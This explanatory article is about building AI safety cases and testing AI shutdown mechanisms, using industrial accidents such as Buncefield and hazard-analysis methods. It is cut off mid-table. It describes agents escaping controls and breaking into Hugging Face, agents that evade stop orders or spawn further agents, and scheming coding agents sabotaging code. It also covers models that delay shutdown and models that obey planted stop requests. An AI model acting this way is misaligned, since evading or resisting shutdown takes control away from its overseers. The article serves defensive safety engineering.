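# Breaking AI Safety Cases into Checkable Steps, and Testing Shutdown Mechanisms Against Them

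## What is a safety case, and why is "we can shut it down" not yet one?

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators of almost all highly complex industries now use safety cases, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), and in recent years researchers have been adapting them to artificial intelligence. A safety case for an AI system may well depend on the claim that people can stop the system if it starts to do harm. A shutdown mechanism, which journalists and legislators usually call a kill switch, consists of the people, software and hardware that together stop the system.

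Whether shutdown mechanisms work became an urgent question in 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that act through software tools, often over many steps) escaped OpenAI's controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that summer. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that in September the heads of rival AI companies backed a call to slow development.

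### Claim, argument and evidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. Under that standard, a safety case must be a compelling, comprehensible and valid argument that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". A case for an agent that drafts emails inside one company therefore does not apply to the same agent with access to the company's bank account. Comprehensible means that someone other than the author can follow the reasoning and find any faults in it.

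A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is what someone has observed, measured or calculated. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a family claims that everyone will get out of the house if a fire starts at night. Their argument is that the smoke will reach the alarm on the landing, the alarm will sound, the noise will wake everyone, and they will have time to get down the stairs. Their evidence is a receipt for the alarm, their memory of pressing its test button last week, and perhaps a timed practice run. Each item supports only part of the argument. The receipt, for example, shows that the family bought an alarm, but not that it will sound.

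In the year to March 2019, English fire crews found battery-powered smoke alarms in 7,692 of the homes where they attended fires, and in 2,899 of those homes (38%) the alarm had failed to sound, according to the BBC's *Smoke alarms fail in a third of house fires*. The failure rate for mains-powered alarms was 21%. Missing or faulty batteries caused 20% of failures, and incorrect positioning caused 45%. Pressing the test button will reveal a dead battery, but an alarm in the wrong place can pass that test every week and still stay silent in a fire. Landlord Today's *Alarms fail to go off in nearly 500 flat fires* (2025) reports nearly 500 failures in medium and high-rise flats in the year to March 2025, most of them involving mains-powered alarms. That count comes from a software vendor's analysis of official data and is given without the total number of fires, so it cannot show whether the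 failure rate has changed.

AISI expects safety cases for AI to draw on more varied evidence than this, including experiments, mathematical arguments and facts about the company that runs the system. It admits that nobody can yet write a full case for models much more capable than those in use when it set out its plans, because too many scientific questions are open. Meanwhile, researchers can write sketches, which set out the argument in detail and mark where evidence is missing.

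### A mechanism that exists and a mechanism that works

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a large quantity of petrol in a tank. A failure mode is a particular way something can fail. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the examples of a valve that "does not open" and software whose timeout runs out too early. People have failure modes too, in what they do or fail to do. Naming a failure mode helps identify a test. For example, "smoke from the kitchen does not reach the landing" is specific enough to check, while "the alarm might not work" is too vague to show what to check.

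The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, on 11 December 2005 shows that a shutdown mechanism can be installed and still fail when it is needed. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards, says that the gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 3.05 a.m. while petrol was flowing in. The control room screen then showed a constant level while the real level kept rising, and none of the three alarms that depended on the gauge could go off. An independent switch was supposed to close the incoming valves automatically, but it failed. Petrol began to spill from the roof at about 5.37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, soon after six. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

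The switch had a lever for testing. Raising the lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm circuit, while lowering it disabled the switch. Between tests, a padlock was supposed to hold the lever level. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was there to deter tampering, so they left it off. Staff tested the switch periodically, but after a test the lever could stay in the lower position or drop into it, disabling the switch until somebody noticed. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, maintenance tests had found that the switch worked, while the operating staff said that it did not.

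The control room screen also displayed a red emergency "stop" button, meant to close all the valves at the side of the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and the maintenance contractor had never tried the button.

A document can have the form of a safety case and still lack the evidence. The operator had filed the safety report required by law, in which it asserted that the site complied with industry codes. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the walls meant to hold back spilled fuel did not meet those codes, and that the operator would have discovered this if it had reviewed the walls' design while writing the report. Auditors had also visited the site, but they looked at whether a system was in place and did not check whether it was effective.

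### How industry builds an emergency shutdown

The switch on Tank 912 was part of a standard type of equipment called a safety instrumented system. Lundteigen's university course text *Safety Instrumented Systems* (2026) divides such a system into three parts. Sensors detect that something is wrong (a pushbutton also counts, since it brings in a person's judgement). A logic solver, usually a dedicated industrial computer, decides whether to act. Final elements, such as valves, motors and relays, change something physical.

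Her worked example is a tank under pressure. A transmitter on the tank sends its reading to the logic solver, which compares it with a "high high" limit, set above the "high" limit that only sounds an alarm. If the pressure passes the "high high" limit, the logic solver signals a small electrically operated valve, which makes the main shutdown valve close. The command is often an "off" signal, which engineers like because a cut wire, a common fault, then also shuts the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected.

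Emergency shutdown covers the whole plant. Operators usually start it by hand, but confirmed detection of fire or gas starts it automatically. It has several levels. On an offshore platform, the highest level, for abandoning the platform, triggers every level below it, down to closing individual valves. In the most severe events, the system also disconnects the backup power supplies after a delay. Lundteigen stresses that separate safety systems need their own sensors, logic and final elements, because if they shared a logic solver, its failure could disable them all.

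A stop happens only if all three parts work. At Buncefield, the independent switch failed as a sensor. The red button failed at a later step, so the valves would have stayed open even if a supervisor had noticed the danger and correctly decided to stop.

### What "kill switch" means for AI

An AI system has no single point at which it can be shut off. In *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, define a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that people believe are contributing to a harmful event. They themselves draw the comparison with refineries and chemical plants. For AI, they argue, a kill switch can sit at many levels, from the chips and buildings that a model runs on to the software and networks through which it acts.

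At each level the intervention can be narrow or broad. Someone can block one internet address or many, and disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. Software has the same range. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. Broader interventions catch more but also disrupt more people who have done nothing wrong.

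Each level also has an "intervention owner", Feldgoise and colleagues' term for whoever has the technical control to carry out the stop. The owner may not be the model's developer. For example, a company that rents its computers can end its own processes but has to ask the company it rents from to switch off the building. The right owner also depends on the incident. Blocking an account or address may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, someone would first have to find where it is running, and then several owners might have to act together.

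In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether US authorities could cut a rogue AI's electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both swiftly and lawfully. They identify five failure modes, including the difficulty of finding the machines, legal uncertainty, and on-site backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. Their conclusion applies to a government that has to force a shutdown, and much less to a company willing to unplug its own servers.

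### What the bare sentence leaves open

Scribner quotes President Trump making the simplest version of this claim, that we "always have something to stop them". Companies make more careful versions. Someone who hears only "we can shut it down" still does not know the following.

- Which copies "it" refers to. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so stopping one server can leave the others working. An agent may have started further agents, and customers may be running the same model on machines of their own.
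- How fast the stop takes effect. Even a working red button at Buncefield might have needed several minutes to close the valves. Under OpenAI's new procedure, as Scribner describes it, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Half an hour may be fine for an agent that writes reports and far too long for one that moves money.
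- Who does it. The Buncefield supervisors controlled only one of their three incoming pipelines. To stop the other two, short of the automatic switch, they had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on a neighbouring company's site. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would pull the trigger under the laws now on offer.
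- What resistance the mechanism can overcome. Petrol does not look for a way round a closed valve, but an agent might. MuleSoft advertises that its stop order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", which is at least a definite claim. Whether highly capable models will try to subvert such controls is one of the questions on which, according to AISI, researchers disagree widely.
- How anyone knows. The answer could be a sentence in a brochure, a demonstration by the vendor or an unannounced drill run by outsiders. AISI also counts the failure of a red team (people whose task is to defeat a safeguard) as evidence, provided there is good reason to think that the team was capable and really wanted to succeed.

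Suppose a company says of one of its agents, "we can shut it down", and two reviewers check the claim. The first watches an engineer press a button, sees the agent's process end ten seconds later, and reports that the claim is true. The second discovers that the agent had earlier started another agent on a customer's cloud account, which is still sending messages an hour after the button was pressed, and reports that the claim is false. The reviewers agree about what happened but disagree about what "it" includes and what counts as "shut down". Pressing the button again would not settle this, because the company has not specified what either term means.

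Experts talk past each other in much the same way. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable". He had in mind servers the company controls, in a place it knows, and he described the same job on a global scale as "an almost impossible thing to do". Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, called the AI kill switch "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". He and Vermeer could both be right, because Vermeer was describing only the local cutoff as trivial.

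The company could have made a more specific claim: "Either of two duty engineers, acting alone, can end this agent and every agent it has started, on our own servers and in our customers' accounts, within five minutes of an alarm, even when the agent has instructions to keep running." That may well be untrue, but the reviewers can test it. They start the agent, let it launch others in both places, instruct it to keep running, raise the alarm and time the shutdown. They can still disagree about whether five minutes is soon enough, and whether an agent told to resist is a fair stand-in for one that resists unprompted.

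## How is a safety claim broken into parts that can each be checked?

The company in the last example ended up with a testable claim that either of two duty engineers can end the agent, and every agent it has started, within five minutes of an alarm. A single test of that claim gives only a pass or a fail. If some agents are still running after five minutes, the result does not show whether the engineer was slow, the stop order never arrived, or an agent received it but kept running. To find out, the company has to break the claim into links that someone can check separately.

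### One claim, taken apart

The company first states the top claim, specifying which system it covers, in what setting, for how long, and what would count as failure. Leaving any of these open causes problems later. For example, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer does not intend. The case did not define "severe harm". According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the six outside reviewers had to adopt their own threshold (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident). They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few DeepMind teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

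Next, the company splits the claim into links that would together make it true:

- Decision: within three minutes of the alarm, one of the two engineers gives the stop order.
- Delivery: within one more minute, the order reaches every running agent that the first agent has started, directly or through others.
- Halting: every agent that receives the order ends within a minute, even if it has instructions to keep running.

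These cover only the middle of a shutdown, whose full chain has seven links, from detection to confirmation.

The company then writes down the warrant, the reason the links are enough. Here, the warrant is that the time limits add up to five minutes and the links cover every agent. Once this is written down, a reviewer can find the flaw in it. An agent might start another just after the order has gone out, in which case all three links could be true and the top claim false. The company needs either a fourth link (no agent can start another once an engineer has given the order) or a narrower claim.

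Each link also needs a list of failure modes, a test, a pass criterion, an owner and an expiry date. A completed record for the delivery link, with invented details, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Link | Delivery: within one minute of the stop order, it reaches every running agent that the first agent has started, directly or through others. |
| Scope | Agent version 4.2 with its current permissions, on the company's servers and in the accounts of its six customers. |
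| Failure modes | (1) The register of running agents omits one. (2) The company's login for a customer's account has expired. (3) The order travels over a network that the agents have overloaded. |
| Test | The agent starts 20 others, at least two in each customer's account, and loads the network heavily. An engineer gives the stop order. A tester compares the agents that received it with the cloud providers' own lists of running processes. |
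| Pass criterion | All 20 receive the order within 60 seconds, in ten runs out of ten. |
| Owner | Head of platform operations. |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or at once if the model, its permissions or the list of customers changes. |
| Last result | Failed, 3 November 2026. In the fourth run, two agents in one customer's account never received the order, because the login had expired (failure mode 2). |
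| Open defeater | An agent could use a stolen login to start another in an account that the tester does not check. The safety director has accepted this risk until 1 February 2027. |

The company sets the pass criterion before the test, so that nobody can decide afterwards that 18 agents out of 20 was good enough. The owner is the person who has to repair the link and answer for an overdue test. The expiry date is needed because a result describes the system on the day of the test, and AI systems change quickly. DeepMind's case depended partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness also makes a product more useful, so the developer would try to increase it.

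### Writing the argument down

Engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram to show which parts depend on which. Researchers at the University of York developed one widely used notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which briefly explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a circle holds a reference to evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications, and a hollow diamond marks a goal not yet developed. In the company's diagram, the five-minute claim would sit at the top with decision, delivery and halting beneath it, and a circle under delivery would cite the test log. By drawing the arrows between these goals, the author asserts that the lower three are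 sufficient for the top one. The standard warns that using the notation does not make the argument true.

Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) is a simpler scheme that uses the same three parts as the smoke alarm example. A CAE diagram shows the argument as a separate element, whereas a GSN author may connect one goal directly to another and leave the reader to work out the reasoning.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter form of CAE that allows only five kinds of argument step. These include decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, and substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as a test agent in place of the real one. Every step needs a side-claim, their term for the warrant. Wherever possible, the step should also be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims and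 the side-claim are true, the larger claim must be true.

Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to look for defeaters, which are recorded reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log showing that two agents never got the order. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, whether or not the claim is true. For example, the test agents may all have run in one data centre, so the test showed nothing about agents in others. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its authors have either answered each defeater or accepted it as residual doubt. GSN now has a similar device, a "counter goal", which challenges another element and can lead the author to mark that element as defeated, according to *Dialectic Extension*, a manual page for a GSN drawing tool.

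DeepMind's reviewers used defeaters to challenge its argument that a misaligned AI would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. They offered two counter-examples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike crash, with an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone, exceeds it, and one counter-example is enough against a claim that severe harm requires stealth.

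### Finding the ways a link can fail

The company can only test for failure modes that somebody has thought of. Safety engineers have three main methods of finding them.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with individual components. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it. Analysts usually multiply these scores to get a "risk priority number", which shows what to fix first. At Buncefield, an analyst who asked what would happen without the padlock on the test lever would have found a failure that scored very badly for detection. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts FMEA with methods that look at how components interact. FMEA is thorough about individual components, but it can easily miss an accident in which every component does what its designer intended.

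A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst puts one bad outcome at the top and works down through the combinations of faults that could produce it, joining them with "and" or "or". For the five-minute claim, the top event is "an agent is still running", and the three links join under an "or" because a failure in any one of them is enough. For the overflow at Buncefield, the stuck gauge and the disabled switch join under an "and" because either device could have prompted a stop if it had worked. If the same fault appears on both sides of an "and", the two safeguards are not fully independent. According to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), fault trees work especially well for systems that consist mostly of hardware. They do not help with bad outcomes that the analyst has not thought of.

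In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, the analyst first maps who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. For every command, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when they should not, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. After that, the analyst asks why any of these might happen. The cause may be a broken part, a false belief, a missing report or two managers with conflicting aims. STPA produces no probabilities, and it will overlook any controller that the analyst leaves off the map.

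The methods are complementary. The driverless-car company Waymo lists all three among its techniques in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), and found STPA important for finding dangerous interactions that are not obvious from the parts alone.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, in which an AI agent that does research inside an AI company might smuggle out the company's code. One of the commands Mylius examined was "Blue Team shuts down deployment", where the blue team is the developers who maintain the monitoring. The team might fail to shut the agent down during a theft, shut it down when there was no theft, act too late, or keep it off long after solving the problem.

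He then looked for reasons why the team might act too late. In one scenario, the team detects the attempted theft but lets the agent keep running because the company is rushing to finish an important project. The team persuades itself that closer monitoring would be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. Because the alarm and the off switch both work, an analyst who checked the equipment part by part would probably have missed this failure mode, but it belongs in the record for the decision link. In another scenario, a command is supposed to wipe the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug stops the wipe from finishing. Nobody finds out because the system has no way to confirm that the wipe is complete.

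This is evidence that STPA can find failure modes worth testing, but weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives. Mylius worked from a paper design, and the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so gaps were to be expected. He says that other systematic methods might have reached similar results. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and the judgement about which incidents would have been prevented was made with hindsight.

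The results of STPA can also structure a safety case. Mylius suggests claiming first that the system avoids each loss, then that it prevents each hazard behind that loss, and continuing through the unsafe commands to the scenarios that explain them. Evidence about safeguards supports the lowest claims. When the system changes, its operator can trace which claims need to be rechecked.

### Four links in a theorem

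The same approach works on a proposal that nobody has built. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) addresses the worry that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Building on earlier papers, Conitzer suggests giving the AI the primary goal of being switched off. The AI would then do useful work as a secondary goal, because it cannot reach the first.

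He imagines two sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), one inside the other, with the AI in the inner one. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability also gives the AI a way out. A simple, fast shutdown button sits just outside the inner sandbox. For example, the designers could set up a public website and have a single visit to it open the inner sandbox. An AI that gained free access to the web could then go straight to the button, and would have no reason to do anything else with that access.

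Conitzer offers an informal theorem about when this would work. He describes an AI by its capabilities vector, which is a list of scores, one for each ability. Take any dangerous vector *c*. He assumes that there is a vector *a*, lower than *c* on every score, for which four things hold:

1. An AI with capabilities *a*, or anything above *a*, can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will at some point try out an AI with capabilities *b*, where *a* < *b* < *c*, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
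3. That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
4. The developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The conclusion is that they never create an AI with capabilities *c*. Before creating one, they would have tried an AI with capabilities *b*, which would have broken out and pressed the button, and they would have stopped there. The reasoning is valid, so only the four assumptions are open to doubt, and each can be treated as a link in the argument.

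The first link holds only if the designers anticipated every dangerous ability, because they won't have built an exit for one that nobody thought of. Developers can test part of this today by building an exit for each ability on their list and checking that models with that ability can use it. Such tests don't cover abilities missing from the list.

The second condition fails if capability jumps sharply from one model to the next. If one model is too weak to leave the inner sandbox and the next is already dangerous, nobody gets a warning. Outsiders could check a developer's records to see whether it finished evaluating each model before trying a stronger one, and how far the scores rose each time. But past increases don't limit how large the next one can be. The condition also requires *b* to be lower than *c* on every score, so a previous model that was better than the dangerous one at even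 a single task would not count as the warning.

Whether the AI actually presses the button is the easiest of the four links to test now. A developer could put a current model in the two sandboxes, leave it an exit it is able to use, and count how often it goes straight to the button. Conitzer reports no such experiment, but he suggests what might go wrong. A model previously trained to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task. It might first start other AIs to make sure that the shutdown had worked. Or it might have learned to pursue the right goal only in situations like the evaluation. A good result would support the link for current models, but the theorem requires the link to hold for a model close to the danger line.

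The fourth link depends on what people do, so no laboratory test can settle it. After a shutdown, the developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and start again because they want the work done. An outsider can check whether a company has promised in writing to stop, and who could overrule that promise. But the theorem is about "we", so one company's restraint is not enough if its competitor carries on. Mylius's scenario of the delayed shutdown involves the same pressure.

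Conitzer calls his assumptions "rather strong" and says their purpose is to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. He hopes that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures would at least do no harm, but he has not proved that either. He also sees a practical danger in adding it, which is that people might come to depend on an AI that reaches the shutdown button after years of useful work.

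### An objection from safety engineers

Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that people usually justify adopting safety cases by their record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That record doesn't justify using them for AI if developers leave out the techniques those industries use.

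Their main complaint is that many AI safety cases start too late, with a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They say an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. They also find the analysis of hazards thin. One influential paper counts only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear whether a badly specified goal is a hazard before it causes harm on that scale. And they criticise a published template that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no warrant to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

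Feakins and colleagues accept that the work's testing is rigorous and that some quantitative methods will not transfer to AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reply more fully in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Fault trees and FMEA suit systems that people design to a precise specification and that behave predictably. Developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, often have no agreed right answer to measure it against, and may rely on a supplier who changes the model without notice. Under those conditions, nobody can list every hazard at the design stage.

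That is a good reason to keep revising a safety case, but it does not excuse an undefined harm or a missing warrant, both of which an author can fix without learning anything new about the model. The reply is even weaker for shutdown mechanisms. Alarms, logins, servers and duty rotas are ordinary engineering, which people design to a specification, so the older methods should fit them better than they fit the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) likewise recommend, in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, treating the AI as an untrusted black box and concentrating on the system around it, including checks that run outside the AI.

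### RobotCorp: a worked example

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a case of this kind for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work alongside people, and wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The team had hoped to reuse DeepMind's scheming case, as a carmaker might reuse the safety case for a part bought from a supplier. They couldn't, because DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google under Google's own oversight, and its threshold for harm was far too high for a company whose robots could injure someone.

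The top claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The safety case allots half of this probability to harm that involves human malice and half to harm that does not. It then splits the non-malicious half equally between mistakes and scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. The warrant for adding the shares back up is that every possible harm belongs to exactly one branch. A defeater for this warrant is that nobody has tested the rule on harms with mixed causes.

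Barrett and colleagues then split scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances. They note that they have not yet divided the allowed probability between the two branches. The claim for the first branch is a probability below 1 in 40,000, which could use up the whole allowance and leave nothing for the second. They also list as an open defeater that nobody has derived the original figure of 1 in 10,000.

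The argument about the robots' code has three parts: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, physical limits on the robot prevent injury even if the code is bad, and checks on the code catch sabotage. The authors inherited the first part from DeepMind and expect to drop it. The third originally rested on a warrant that oversight which works on human employees will work equally well on an AI. They withdrew that warrant because it contained no measurable quantity, so no test could have counted against it. They now claim instead that the checks will catch at least a stated proportion of deliberately planted sabotage, at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The imagined saboteur writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many small changes.

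The new warrant is that four properties of the checks are together enough, provided that no single fault can defeat two of them. The checks must cover every change, be independent of one another, and examine changes in combination, and someone must respond to what they find. A defeater is recorded against independence. RobotCorp would choose several checking tools because they seemed different, but if they all missed the same faults, together they would catch no more than one tool would.

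The response is a shutdown claim. When RobotCorp confirms that the agent has been scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws everything the agent has written since the last verified version of the code until someone rechecks it. The proposed test is to trigger a real alarm, run the whole procedure, and record how long the suspension takes, whether RobotCorp withdraws all the code it should, and how often the alarm goes off for no reason. As a link record, this is unfinished because it has no time limit for the suspension and no named owner. It does have a kind of expiry, since if RobotCorp changes the model, the software around it or its permissions, the agent may only propose code until it passes the tests again.

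Most of the evidence for the new checks is marked "to be gathered". The case was therefore changed from supporting a decision on whether to deploy the agent to supporting only a decision on whether RobotCorp should pay for the controls and tests that might one day justify deployment.

They also found three ways in which the shutdown could come too late. Harmful code might reach a robot before anyone reacts, so every change has to pass the checks before it joins the product. The agent might become more capable during the three months, so it is tested again after any update. The third is harder to answer, because suspending the agent does nothing about code in robots that customers have already bought. For those, RobotCorp would have to rely on the robots' physical limits, an audit of every version that contains the agent's work and, if the audit failed, a recall. The chance that harmful code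 gets past all of these would stay in the case as residual risk.

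## What has to go right for an AI system to be stopped, and how does each step fail?

RobotCorp could suspend its coding agent on time while the agent's faulty code keeps running in its customers' robots, so a claim that ends when the agent halts misses part of the danger. A claim that starts with an alarm also misses part of it, because people may not notice the problem in time to raise one. The full shutdown chain has seven links.

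Suppose the company with the five-minute claim uses its agent to pay invoices for six customers. Its chain might read:

1. Detection: within one minute of the agent ordering a payment to an account that the customer has not approved, an alarm reaches both duty engineers.
2. Decision: within three minutes of the alarm, one of the engineers, acting alone, orders the stop.
3. Delivery: within one more minute, the order reaches every place where the agent, or anything it has started, is running.
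4. Halting: within a further minute, every running copy ends, whatever the model outputs.
5. End of effects: once the last copy has ended, no bank or other service accepts an instruction that the agent sent, scheduled or delegated, and none of its logins work.
6. Safe state: the company's records show correctly which invoices the agent has paid, staff can pay urgent ones by hand, and no copy starts again until an engineer restarts it.
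7. Confirmation: within ten minutes of the order, records that neither the agent nor the engineers can alter show that every copy has ended and that no service has accepted a later instruction.

This list of seven links combines the sensors, logic and final elements of an industrial shutdown with further steps that lawyers and computer scientists have described for AI agents. No standard or paper sets out the same list, and another author might divide it differently, for example by making restart a separate link. The numbering is not the order of work, since engineers may have to cancel a scheduled payment before they halt the agent that scheduled it.

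Which steps are difficult depends on the machine. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes four cases. With an escalator, anyone can see the danger and press the red button, and stopping is usually safe. A chemical plant needs trained operators to shut it down in a set sequence, because an abrupt stop can cause the explosion they want to prevent. On a railway, a halted train endangers the one behind it, so the warning has to reach that train too. An AI agent can combine all these difficulties, and it may also act to defeat the stop. Perez adds six scenarios in which a stop fails, ranging from a kitchen fire to a possible mass-casualty event.

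### Detection

An alarm is useful only if somebody understands it. In 2014, control room alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, indicated high pressure. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, but the staff blamed water in the vent pipes, a long-standing problem there. The chemical escaped and killed four workers. The invoice company risks the same mistake if its alarm also goes off every time a customer takes on a new supplier.

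Sometimes no single event is serious enough to set off an alarm. In Perez's "drifting assistant" scenario, an ordinary assistant moves beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, and only the whole sequence looks wrong. Perez cites a monitor built by Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) that caught 94.7% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Whether that is enough warning depends on the agent's speed. If it takes a step every ten seconds, the warning comes 37 seconds ahead. The company's engineers have three minutes to decide, so the monitor would have to pause the agent automatically.

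The agent may also interfere with the evidence, and a monitor that relies on the agent's own log is vulnerable to this. In the scenario Perez calls the "dual-use catastrophe", a system bypasses the safeguard on a dangerous capability, and proof that would justify stopping it may become scarcer as the stakes rise. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends recording the agent's actions through a one-way channel during tests, so that the agent can neither read the findings nor change the records. It also treats the loss of adequate monitoring as a reason to stop the test.

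### Decision

People often fail to stop something even when a rule requires it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and "go around" if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to Flight Safety Foundation research that Perez cites. The figure measures how often crews follow the rule, not how often continuing ends badly. If trained pilots so rarely follow this rule, a company has little reason to assume that its engineers will order a stop just because the procedure requires it.

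Bystanders also hesitate to stop a machine. On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot show that the campaign made the difference, but they give some reason to practise using a stop button as well as installing one.

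In other cases, the person who sees the danger has no power to act. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. Oil refineries have a similar problem. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the operator in charge of the unit order one. The invoice company could give its customers' clerks a direct line to the duty engineers, since a clerk may be the first to see a wrong payment.

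If ordering a stop is too easy, the wrong person may do it. Perez describes a stranger who took on the owner's display name and gave orders to an agent. The agent gave away its administrator rights, erased its files and stopped running, all without checking who he was. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that some models also obey stop requests planted in the files they are reading. The company therefore has to check who sent an order. Perez argues that this check should run outside the agent, so that the agent never judges whether a valid order applies to it.

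### Delivery

Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, if a train stopped on the line, its rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping small explosive charges to the rail to signal following drivers to stop. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal, so a breakdown in communication also required the driver to stop.

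AI agents usually keep running unless they receive an order to stop. An operator can reverse this by giving an agent permission that lapses unless somebody renews it every few minutes. Researchers have proposed the same for AI chips, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renewed their authorisation. As Perez points out, the protection then depends on who decides whether to renew, and on what evidence.

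The order also has to reach the right places. An agent has a model, which produces text, and a program, which turns that text into actions such as payments. The two often run on different firms' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt the agent, and interrupting it at any one of them leaves something behind.

| Site | What a stop there can leave behind | Usually controlled by |
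|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions already issued may still take effect. | Model provider |
| The program's access to tools | The program may try again or use another tool. | Company using the agent |
| The server running the program | The program can start again on another server. | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
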